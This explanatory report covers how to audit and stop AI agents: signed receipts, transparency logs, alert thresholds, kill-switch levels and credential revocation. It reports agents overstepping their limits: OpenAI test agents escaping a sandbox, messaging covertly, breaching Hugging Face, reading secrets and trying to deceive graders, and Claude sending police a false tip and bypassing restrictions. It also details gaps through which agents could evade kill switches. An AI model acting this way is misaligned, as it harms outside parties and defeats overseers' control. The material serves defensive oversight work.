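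Deleting the end of the chain is easier than rewriting it. If the employee removes receipt 3, the first two still verify and don't show that a third existed. Farley thinks this omission most needs a defence, because an operator with something to hide will usually want to hide the latest receipt. The gateway can sign a statement of how many receipts exist and what the last hash is, but this helps only if the statement leaves the company, because anybody who can delete the receipts could also delete a statement stored beside them. Even if the company sends a statement to its auditor every hour, up to an hour of receipts is still unprotected.

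### Payments that never got a receipt

Anchoring doesn't help if the agent pays by a route that bypasses the gateway, because there is no receipt to protect. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes this problem from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check but lists only three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four.

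Zhao proves that an auditor cannot rule out omissions by examining the log alone. Suppose the auditor has to decide whether a manager approved every payment in March. In one possible history, the company made only the payments recorded in its hash chain, all of them approved. In another, it also made an unapproved payment and left it out. The auditor receives the same chain in both cases, so any method that relies on the chain alone must give the same answer, and "yes" would be wrong in the second. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

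The purchasing company already has an outside record in its bank statement. The auditor should match every payment on the statement to a receipt and every receipt to a payment. A single payment without an approval disproves the company's claim, as long as the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim is harder, since the auditor has to account for every payment, including any from accounts that the company hasn't mentioned. If the company has lost part of the approval log, Zhao would call the claim undecidable and report the loss separately, because a missing record doesn't prove that the payment wasn't approved.

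The bank could also sign receipts itself. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. A hijacked agent can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the bank's key. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to check, not counting the time needed to reach the log, and occupies 467 bytes. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a receipt format in which the caller can add a second signature to the same record.

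The main problem with Figuera's proposal is that services have little reason to take part, and he puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The agent could also act through a service that issues no receipts, or a dishonest service could sign a false one. For payments, a bank statement already provides much of the benefit, although it usually lacks a signature that outsiders can check.

### Two auditors, two histories

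A dishonest company could keep two chains, one with the payment to supplier 23 and one without, and show them to different auditors. Both chains would pass verification. This is called a split view. A transparency log, an append-only record that lets outsiders detect altered or deleted entries, can help expose it.

Most transparency logs arrange hashes in a tree. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the hashes of the three receipts, and let H(x, y) be the hash of x and y together. The log first computes N = H(L₁, L₂) and then a single value for the whole log, called the root:

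root of three receipts = H(N, L₃)

To prove that receipt 1 is in the log, the log's operator supplies L₂ and L₃. The auditor hashes receipt 1, combines it with those two values and compares the result with the published root. Even with a million entries, this proof needs only about 20 hashes. When a fourth receipt arrives, the root changes:

root of four receipts = H(N, H(L₃, L₄))

The operator can now supply N, L₃ and L₄. The auditor can use these to recompute both roots and confirm that the log has grown without any change to its first three entries.

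None of this stops the operator from signing two different roots and showing each auditor a different one, which is called a split view. The auditors will notice only if they compare roots. Many designs therefore use witnesses, independent parties that countersign each root after checking that it extends the last one they signed. The operator would then need dishonest witnesses to maintain a split view. Toraman warns that registering receipts in a log does not rule out split views unless somebody checks and monitors the log for consistency.

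Even if a log's tree is correct, an auditor may not receive every receipt. Figuera points out that a log might return only ten of an agent's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass verification. The auditor can avoid this by downloading the whole log. The company can also publish receipts in several logs, so that one dishonest operator can't hide a receipt on its own.

### A gateway that signs false decisions

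An attacker who takes over the gateway can make it allow a $9,000 payment and sign a normal receipt for it. The payment is then on the bank statement, the chain is intact, and every auditor has the same copy.

Dobrin and Chmiel designed their kernel's log so that an attacker who controls the kernel can't replace it with a new history. The kernel signs an entry for every action it allows. The chain of entries also carries a signature from the operator's key, which the operator keeps outside the kernel, for example in a hardware token. The kernel has only the matching public key, so the attacker can't produce the operator signature that a replacement log would need.

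The operator's signature doesn't show that the decision was correct, especially if software adds it automatically. To check that, an auditor takes the original request and the policy then in force, works out what the kernel should have decided, and compares this with the decision it signed. If the policy sets a $5,000 limit and the kernel signed "allow" for a $9,000 request, the mismatch is evidence of a compromise or a serious bug.

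The auditor needs more than the receipts to do this. Farley forbids raw tool arguments in a receipt, so the company has to keep the payment requests separately and let the auditor check them against their hashes. To check the $20,000 daily budget, the auditor also needs a record of every payment from the previous 24 hours. If the compromised gateway recorded $4,900 while sending $9,000 to the bank, recomputing the decision would give "allow" and only the bank statement would reveal the fraud.

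Dobrin and Chmiel's software includes 18 tests of the log's integrity. In these tests, the checks detected deleted entries, including those removed from the end, and an attacker with only one of the two keys could not forge a valid signed root. A background program also compares the running kernel's hash with a release list signed by the operator, so it should detect a replaced kernel.

But the operator here is the company itself, so the second key protects the company from its gateway and does much less to protect outsiders from the company. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that an operator could sign a malicious policy, which outsiders might detect afterwards but could not prevent. They have a prototype that requires several people to sign. The design also requires log entries only for allowed actions, so an auditor can't rely on the log to find false denials.

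### The Internet-Drafts of 2026

Several authors have submitted receipt formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Three of them differ considerably in how much they specify:

| | Farley | Sahu | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A gateway's decision | An attempted action and whether it succeeded | "Sealing" of agent actions |
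| Hash chain | Optional | Required | Not specified |
| What each link covers | The previous receipt, rewritten in a standard form | The exact bytes of the previous receipt | Not specified |
| Policy in force | Optional hash that outsiders can recompute | No separate field | Not specified |
| Latest version | August 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Expires | 2 March 2027 | 17 February 2027 | 19 January 2027 |

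As of early December 2026, all three are current individual drafts, not adopted standards. The IETF's page for the June version of Farley's draft listed no publication stream and no known consensus. Sahu's and Singh's drafts have "Network Working Group" at the top, but this is a default heading and doesn't mean a group has adopted them.

With Sahu's links, two programs don't need to agree on how to rewrite a receipt before hashing it, but a database that changes a receipt's spacing will break the chain. Farley's format is still changing. A reviewer who built a separate verifier found contradictory instructions about which bytes to sign, and Farley's August version corrects them. A company that adopts either format now should expect to update its software.

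*PSI AI Agent Action Sealing and Liability Protocol* (Singh, 2026) promises a record from instruction to execution, but the two-page draft specifies no protocol and its abstract stops mid-word. Singh's broader draft, *Proof of Sovereign Integrity (PSI)*, has a hash chain, optional Bitcoin anchoring and three checking nodes, two of which must agree. Singh calls the nodes independent but doesn't specify who should run them. Singh also claims that a sequence counter prevents omissions. A counter reveals a gap in the numbering, such as a missing receipt 2, but not a missing last receipt or a payment that never got a number.

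Some related work is further along. Toraman notes that the IETF published SCITT, a general architecture for transparency logs, as an RFC (a finished IETF document) in June 2026. Toraman's draft applying SCITT to agents is an individual submission, and so is a competing proposal, Mih's *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (2026), last revised on 24 November. An IETF working group has adopted a draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records. According to Zhao, the minimum fields for these records include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so those fields alone couldn't show whether a payment went to the right account.

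### When a receipt can limit an agent

Most of these receipts are for investigations and disputes about liability. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A complete set of receipts could help the company recover money from whoever was at fault, but it would not have stopped the payment to the fraudster.

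A receipt limits the agent only if the agent's actions depend on it. The gateway could write the receipt, wait for proof that it is in the log, and only then send the payment. Payments would then stop whenever the log is down. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a draft that expires on 15 December 2026 unless renewed, applies a similar rule to the user's signed authorisation, which has to be in an append-only log before the agent's software gets control. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in the background to avoid delays, but then a payment can go out even if its receipt never reaches the log.

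The company can also run a reconciler, a program that compares actions with receipts and responds when a receipt is missing. Dobrin and Chmiel's reconciler looks for allowed actions that did not pass through the expected gates. The purchasing company's could compare the bank's list of payments with the receipts every minute and revoke the agent's bank credential if a payment had no receipt. This would catch an agent that had bypassed the gateway, but only after at least one payment had gone out. The agent would also have bypassed the limit of two payments a minute, so it might make many more before the next comparison.

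Checking more often reduces the possible loss but makes false alarms more likely, because some receipts will arrive late. If the company allows five minutes for a receipt to arrive, it will wrongly stop fewer agents, but an agent acting outside the gateway gets five more minutes to spend money.

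## Deciding when to stop an agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about the same kind of test and decided not to stop the test. A company that finds a payment without a receipt has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The missing receipt may mean something is wrong, and the agent keeps working while the company waits for clearer evidence.

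### Three weeks of alerts

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that its customers' models have. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together give the following sequence, with times in UTC.

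| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared server | Staff found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
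| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet at 00:06 on 8 July | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face published its account, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
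| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and made a public disclosure |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face's security software used language models to sort warning signals and connect the important ones. Its staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the stolen credentials. But Hugging Face could not switch off the agents, because they were running at OpenAI, and they went on to attack OpenAI's network.

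On 19 July, OpenAI staff began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the first stop.

Two earlier decisions probably mattered more. On 27 June, the responders correctly traced the suspicious traffic to ExploitGym, a test that asks agents to attack software, so an attack may have looked like normal behaviour. But tracing the traffic to a test did not show that it was harmless, and agents had gained administrator access to the shared server the day before. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the tests after fixing the flaw it knew about. The leaders handling that incident did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, although another team had seen this in May.

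OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. Two members of the US Congress had already introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that names the incident, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### A pause unless staff can rule out danger

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. Automated monitors examine an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a task. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment immediately. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm.

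This changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody can show that it is false. If staff had treated the 19 July alert as severe, they would have had to pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the rule may not have covered that alert, which came from ordinary security software, because OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring.

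OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July and first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert at any time in the first two days would have been early enough. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and one continued its attack on Hugging Face after describing it as "arguably unauthorized".

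The claim is still a judgement made after the event. For its investigation, OpenAI tuned its monitoring to recognise this particular kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors include that tuning, their success here is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind. Paging the security team also doesn't stop an agent by itself, as the June alert showed. Before the incident, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

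### Who pauses and who restarts

Thirty minutes is too long to wait before stopping some agents. At its permitted rate, the purchasing agent could spend $300,000 in that time if it had no daily budget. With a $20,000 daily budget, it could still spend the full amount in two minutes. Suppliers will rarely mind being paid 30 minutes late, so the company would do better to pause payments as soon as a severe alert arrives and use the half hour to decide whether to resume.

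An automatic rule can stop an agent within seconds, but it allows only for the innocent explanations programmed into it. A person can recognise others, but may be asleep or away. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, as did the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI is building a system that ends a test if the people it pages do not respond, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

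OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and these need not be the same people. At the purchasing company, anyone in the accounts department could be allowed to pause the agent, while a restart could require approval from both the finance manager and whoever investigated the alert. A needless pause wastes a little time, but a mistaken restart puts the agent back to work before the cause of the alert is fixed, which is roughly what happened on 7 July.

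Whoever can pause the agent also needs the authority to accept the resulting costs and delays. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic also paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its agents took unauthorised actions, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An on-call engineer is unlikely to order such an expensive pause unless the company has agreed in advance to support the decision.

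### Which signals should count

The purchasing company could watch for four kinds of signal, each of which might have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Example of a trigger | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | The agent uses its whole daily budget by 9.30 a.m. | Several invoices fell due together |
| Refused actions | The gateway refuses ten payments in an hour, when one a week is normal | Someone removed a supplier from the list by mistake |
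| Unusual destinations | The agent tries to contact a server it has never used | A supplier moved its invoices to a new website |
| Monitor alerts | A second model flags reasoning about how to avoid a limit | The agent was explaining the limit to an employee |

A long run of refused actions suggests that the agent is still trying, and a later attempt may succeed. Refusals are easy to overlook because each one means that the gateway worked. According to Fortune (2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, most of which failed. OpenAI's new framework for escalating alerts also covers attempts to get round a boundary, whether or not they succeed.

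OpenAI's investigation suggests that operators could also monitor how long an agent has been failing at its task. The longer OpenAI's agents worked, the more likely they were to join the unauthorised exchange of messages. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in those messages. An operator could therefore pause an agent that has spent several times the usual effort on one task. This would sometimes interrupt an agent close to a legitimate answer, but the operator wouldn't have to judge what the agent is thinking.

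The gateway can count payments and refusals itself, so those signals would be hard for a hijacked agent to falsify. Monitor alerts depend more on what the agent writes, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their outputs to deceive the automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs its monitors used.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Dangerous behaviour is rare in most deployments, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags about 100 harmless sessions and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

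p = 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

Staff may be tempted to ignore a detector that is wrong more than 99% of the time. Whether they should depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let C be the cost of pausing a harmless session and L the loss from letting a dangerous one continue. Pausing on an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and continuing has an expected cost of pL. Pausing is cheaper when

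p > C / (C + L).

If a pause costs $200 and a missed incident costs $1 million, this threshold is 200 / 1,000,200, or 0.02%. An alarm with a 0.9% chance of being real is about 45 times that. Pausing on every alarm would cost the company about $20,000 a day and prevent an expected $900,000 a day in losses. It would remain worthwhile as long as dangerous sessions occurred at least once every 45 days or so.

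The $1 million is a guess, and most companies would find it hard to make a better one. They can instead calculate how much an incident must cost to justify a $200 pause, which is about $22,000 with these alarms. The purchasing agent can lose at most $20,000 a day, so if staff are sure to notice a problem by the next day, an alarm of this quality doesn't quite justify a pause. The more tightly a company limits what an agent can do, the more reliable an alarm must be to justify pausing it. As with the risk threshold for single actions, the right setting depends on how common the danger is as well as on how well the detector works.

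Investigating a hundred alarms a day would also take 50 hours if each takes the full 30 minutes, which is enough work for six to seven people on eight-hour shifts. The responders would probably tire, like people who have to approve a stream of actions. Pausing the agent by default gives some protection against this, because a responder has to find evidence that an alarm is false before letting the agent continue.

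Some real detectors raise more false alarms than this example assumes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. At those rates, the company with 100,000 sessions would get 1,000 false alarms a day, and each alarm would have a 0.09% chance of being real. That is still above the 0.02% threshold, but investigating every alarm would take 500 hours a day. The comparison is rough, since the method is meant to detect harmful user requests, and the researchers measured it against another classifier instead of confirmed harm.

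A second automated check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions that reach it and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. False alarms would fall from 1,000 to ten a day, and the chance that a remaining alarm is real would rise to about 8%. But the company would catch about 85% of dangerous sessions instead of 94%. These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they use similar models.

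Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of past tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Even if each incident had involved a hundred transcripts, only one in 23,000 flagged transcripts would have been part of an incident. That is below the 0.02% threshold, or one in 5,000, so a flag from the first scan alone would not have justified a $200 pause, though it did justify a cheap second review.

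### When the pause does damage

The calculation so far assumes that pausing a dangerous session costs nothing. Suppose instead that an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, and that stopping it halfway leaves both incomplete. Let D be the damage that the pause causes whether or not the alarm is real. Pausing now has an expected cost of (1 − p)C + D, so it is worthwhile only when

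p > (C + D) / (C + L).

If the repair costs $50,000, the threshold rises from 0.02% to 5%, and an alarm with a 0.9% chance of being real no longer justifies a pause. At that chance, a pause is justified only if D is below about $8,700. If D is at least as large as L, pausing never reduces the expected cost, even when staff are certain that the alarm is real. This could be true of an agent that dispatches ambulances, because people might die if it stopped abruptly. Its operator needs people or another system ready to take over before anyone stops it.

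In less extreme cases, the operator can make the pause safer. The agent moving records could finish its current batch, which might take a minute, and then stop with both databases in a consistent state. If that reduced D to $1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.12% and the same alarm would justify a pause. But an agent that is doing harm could also use the extra minute, so ordinary code should control the finishing sequence and accept no new tasks from the model.

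L also falls as the agent proceeds, because a pause prevents only the damage still to come. By 17:37 on 19 July, stopping the tests could no longer keep the 956 secrets from the agents. An operator who waits for a more certain alarm may have less left to protect.

### Actions that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not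 prohibit submitting forms in general.

The police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it and nobody complained. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised the company for taking two months to detect and report it, though the dates in the article show a gap of nearly 12 weeks. Anthropic could have stopped the test at any time during those weeks if anyone had known of a reason to.

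The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and attributed most of them to Claude working around a restriction when it could not complete a task.

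Searches of old records can also miss incidents. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August because its first search had left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic had believed that Claude had no internet connection in those tests, but a configuration mistake had given it one. Even a monitor that receives every transcript will miss some cases. Zhang and colleagues' method missed 6% of the high-priority conversations and 22% of all the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged.

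Outsiders can sometimes provide the signal an operator lacks. Hugging Face published its account three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. An operator can make such reports more likely by having its agents identify themselves to the websites they use and give a contact who can pause them. But someone must still notice the action and recognise that an agent was responsible, which the Philadelphia police had no reason to do.

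A gateway that required human approval for every form submission would have blocked the tip and recorded the attempt. Anthropic has gone further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). It plans to keep access off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

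## Choosing what to cut off

When Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, it also disrupted tests in which nothing had gone wrong. Ending only the test that led to the false tip would have disrupted less research, but something similar could then have happened in other tests. Anyone who stops an agent faces a similar choice, and what is best to cut off depends on what has gone wrong.

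### From one request to a data centre

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which somebody can intervene, from the software through which an agent acts to the hardware and power it runs on. Each level has at least one owner, meaning whoever has the technical means to carry out the stop. The owner may not be the company that developed the model. For the purchasing agent, the options look roughly like this:

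| What to cut | Who can act | How fast | What survives | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The gateway | Before the request runs | The agent, which can send another | Nothing |
| One session | The staff who run the agent | Seconds, once the current step ends | Other sessions, scheduled jobs and credentials | The rest of that task |
| The agent's credentials | The bank or the service that issues them | Between the next call and the token's expiry | The running program and any other credentials | Any program that shares them |
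| The payment tool | The gateway or the bank | At the next call | The agent's other tools | Payments by every agent that uses the tool |
| The bank account | The bank, at the company's request | As fast as the bank responds | The agent and its access to other services | Payroll, rent and all other payments |
| Model inference | The model's provider, or a gateway in front of it | At the next call to the model | Running scripts, requested payments and credentials | Every agent on the same connection |
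| Network addresses | Network staff or an internet provider | Seconds after someone changes the rule | Programs inside the network, and agents that change address | Anyone else who uses those addresses |
| One chip | The data centre's operator | At once, after someone finds the right chip | Copies on other chips | Other jobs on that chip |
| A data centre | Its operator | At once if someone cuts the power, later in an orderly shutdown | Copies elsewhere, and orders already at the bank | Every customer in the building |

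The lower rows aren't always more disruptive. Freezing the bank account would stop payroll, while blocking one network address might affect nobody else. Most levels have a narrow and a broad version. Network staff can block a single address or thousands, and a gateway can refuse one request or all of them. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel refuses all requests when its permitted autonomy is zero.

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone ordering a stop ask where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. These questions are fairly easy to answer if the purchasing agent is splitting invoices. The company can block the payment tool at its own gateway and check the bank's list of payments to confirm that payments have stopped. The agent can keep reading invoices, which does no harm.

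If a malicious invoice has hijacked the agent, the company has to end the session and remove the invoice from the queue, or the next session will read the same instructions. If a thief has copied the agent's bank token, neither step will stop the thief, so the company needs the bank or the token's issuer to act.

Some incidents require cuts by several owners. In July, for example, only OpenAI could end its agents' runs, and only Hugging Face could repair its servers. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that escapes without its operator's knowledge will require similar coordination, and they think the damage might justify a broader cut.

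Cutting off the model or the hardware may not stop an agent completely. The purchasing agent's model probably runs on its provider's machines, while the software that sends payments runs on the company's. Blocking the model prevents new decisions, but a payment script that the agent has already started can continue without it. Disconnecting one chip may achieve even less, because a provider can send the agent's next request to another. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* makes a similar point about the most capable systems, which run across many computers and so can't be shut down by unplugging one.

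Cutting an agent's network access can also cut off the staff who manage it. If they use the same connection, they lose the agent's logs and can no longer send it a stop command. They should keep a separate management connection open that the agent cannot use.

### How long a revoked agent can keep paying

Revoking the agent's credentials might take effect at its next payment or an hour later, depending on how the bank checks them. Many services verify a token only by its signature and expiry time. This is fast, but a bank that does this will accept a revoked token until it expires, because it never checks with the issuer.

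Suppose a hijacked agent can pay through the bank directly, bypassing the gateway and its $20,000 daily budget. The bank enforces only two limits, $5,000 per payment and two payments a minute, so the agent can spend up to $10,000 a minute. If its token has t minutes left when the company revokes its access, it can still make 2t payments worth up to $10,000 × t in total.

| How the bank checks the token | Longest delay | Further payments | Possible loss |
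|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry, with a 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 120 | $600,000 |
| Signature and expiry, with a 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 10 | $50,000 |
| Asks the issuer on every call | Until the next call | Only those in flight | Up to $5,000 each |

The first two rows assume that the agent renewed its token just before the company acted. If the company acts at a random moment, the token has half its life left on average, so the expected figures fall by half, to $300,000 and $25,000.

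The time staff take to decide adds to the loss. If they investigate an alert for 30 minutes while the agent keeps paying, then revoke its access just after it has renewed a 60-minute token, the agent can spend up to $900,000 over 90 minutes. With a 5-minute token, it can spend up to $350,000 over 35 minutes. Once tokens are short, most of the remaining loss comes from the time spent deciding, which is another reason to pause payments as soon as an alert arrives.

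Short tokens also make the agent depend more on the issuer. A 5-minute token needs renewing 288 times a day instead of 24, and if the issuer goes down, the agent stops within five minutes. Checking with the issuer on every call makes the agent even more dependent, because a fail-closed bank would refuse all its payments during an outage. The bank could cache each answer for a minute to reduce the load, but a revoked agent could then make two more payments.

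Payments in flight are those the bank has received but not finished processing. At two payments a minute, there will usually be only one or two in flight, but a bank that collects orders and sends them out at 5 p.m. might hold a whole day's worth. The company may be able to cancel those before 5 p.m.

Software vendors describe both kinds of check. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway for agents, says it evaluates an agent's policy before every tool call, so removing the policy blocks the agent's next call but cannot stop calls already forwarded. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for another agent gateway, calls one of the gateway's commands a "permanent kill switch". The command permanently prevents an agent from delegating authority, but the agent's existing tokens remain valid until they expire.

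If the bank enforced it, the daily budget would limit the loss more reliably than any of these checks, because the agent could spend no more than $20,000 a day however long its token remained valid.

### Three commercial kill switches

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, offers a kill switch that works on credentials. An administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens. Okta says existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them.

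If the purchasing agent holds a fresh 60-minute token and its bank checks only the signature and expiry, the agent can still make 120 payments after an administrator disables all three. The administrator must also revoke the existing token, which helps only if the bank checks for revocation. The company should also find out whether other applications use the same authorisation server, because disabling it would stop them too.

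Nothing triggers Okta's switch automatically. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the administrator. It plans to add automatic triggers but hasn't released any.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose products connect business software, cuts off the agent's access to models. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two policies that customers apply to a model proxy, a gateway between their agents and a model. One policy flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data. The other blocks an agent after a person reviews the flag and decides to quarantine the agent. The reviewer can undo the quarantine, so a false alarm does little harm.

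MuleSoft contrasts this with shutting down the whole runtime (the system the agents run on), which it says takes several minutes and also disconnects every healthy agent. According to Axios, an operator can halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and the switch blocks any credentials the agent needs. Axios also quotes the company's claim that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it."

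The setup instructions support a narrower claim, that the quarantine works only at model proxies where the customer has applied the kill switch policy, and only on gateways the customer manages. The software identifies the agent by a field in its token. If both policies don't use the same field, the reviewer may quarantine one identity while the agent continues under another. An agent that can reach a model through an unprotected proxy, or with a key it found on disk, would also keep working.

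If the customer adds no rules, the policy forwards every request and detects nothing. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and the same kind of anomaly. If the person on duty misses the first alert, the purchasing agent could make 120 more payments before the second.

It is less clear what CrowdStrike's switch cuts off, because the security company's descriptions differ. CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response* says that the switch cuts off access to designated models and providers at a central gateway, and lists control by type of agent as "coming soon". On the page for its autumn release, which warns that it may discuss unreleased features, CrowdStrike (2026) says that the switch uses software on the customer's computers to terminate malicious agents and prevent them from running again. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down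 Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes a press release that makes the same claim and adds that the switch cuts off the agent's network access.

The narrower description is probably accurate for now. In September 2026 a CrowdStrike representative told SiliconANGLE that the company did not yet have a kill switch for rogue agents, at least in the form customers might expect. It launched one on 3 November. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that the live version blocks an agent's route to its models. CrowdStrike also planned to let customers terminate agents on their own computers, but gave no date. CrowdStrike (2026) described the launch as control over model access and a "foundation" for containing agents more widely.

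Blocking the purchasing agent's model at either company's gateway should prevent new decisions from the next model call onwards. It would not cancel payments the model had already requested or stop a thief using the agent's bank token from another machine. Okta's switch can cut off the thief's supply of new tokens, but the agent keeps running and can use any other credentials it has. The company running the agent would need both types of switch, plus a way to revoke the bank token itself.

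### What keeps running after a stop

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called CrowdStrike's switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in comments that Slashdot relayed from CSO Online. She meant that stopping an agent may not undo data access, system changes, messages or transactions it has already begun. Parts of the agent's work may also continue after it stops.

Terminating an agent may not stop its sub-agents. In the earlier delegation example, the purchasing agent gave its sub-agent a token for three payments until noon. If the company terminates the purchasing agent at 10 a.m. and the gateway checks only the sub-agent's own token, the sub-agent can still spend $15,000. If the gateway checks the whole chain of tokens for each payment, revoking the purchasing agent's token stops the sub-agent's payments too. The company should still end the sub-agent's process,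 because it may have other credentials.

Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook. Suppose the agent has scheduled a task that sends a payment file to the bank at 2 a.m. every night. The company's scheduling system runs that task, perhaps with its own credentials, so neither terminating the agent nor revoking the agent's token would stop the next file. Instructions stored in the agent's long-term memory can also persist. If a malicious invoice has planted one there, a new session will read it after the restart.

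Copied credentials can remain in places nobody thinks to check, such as a log file, a script or another company's server. After an incident like July's takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, the operator has to replace every secret the agents could have read, because a copied password still works after the runs end.

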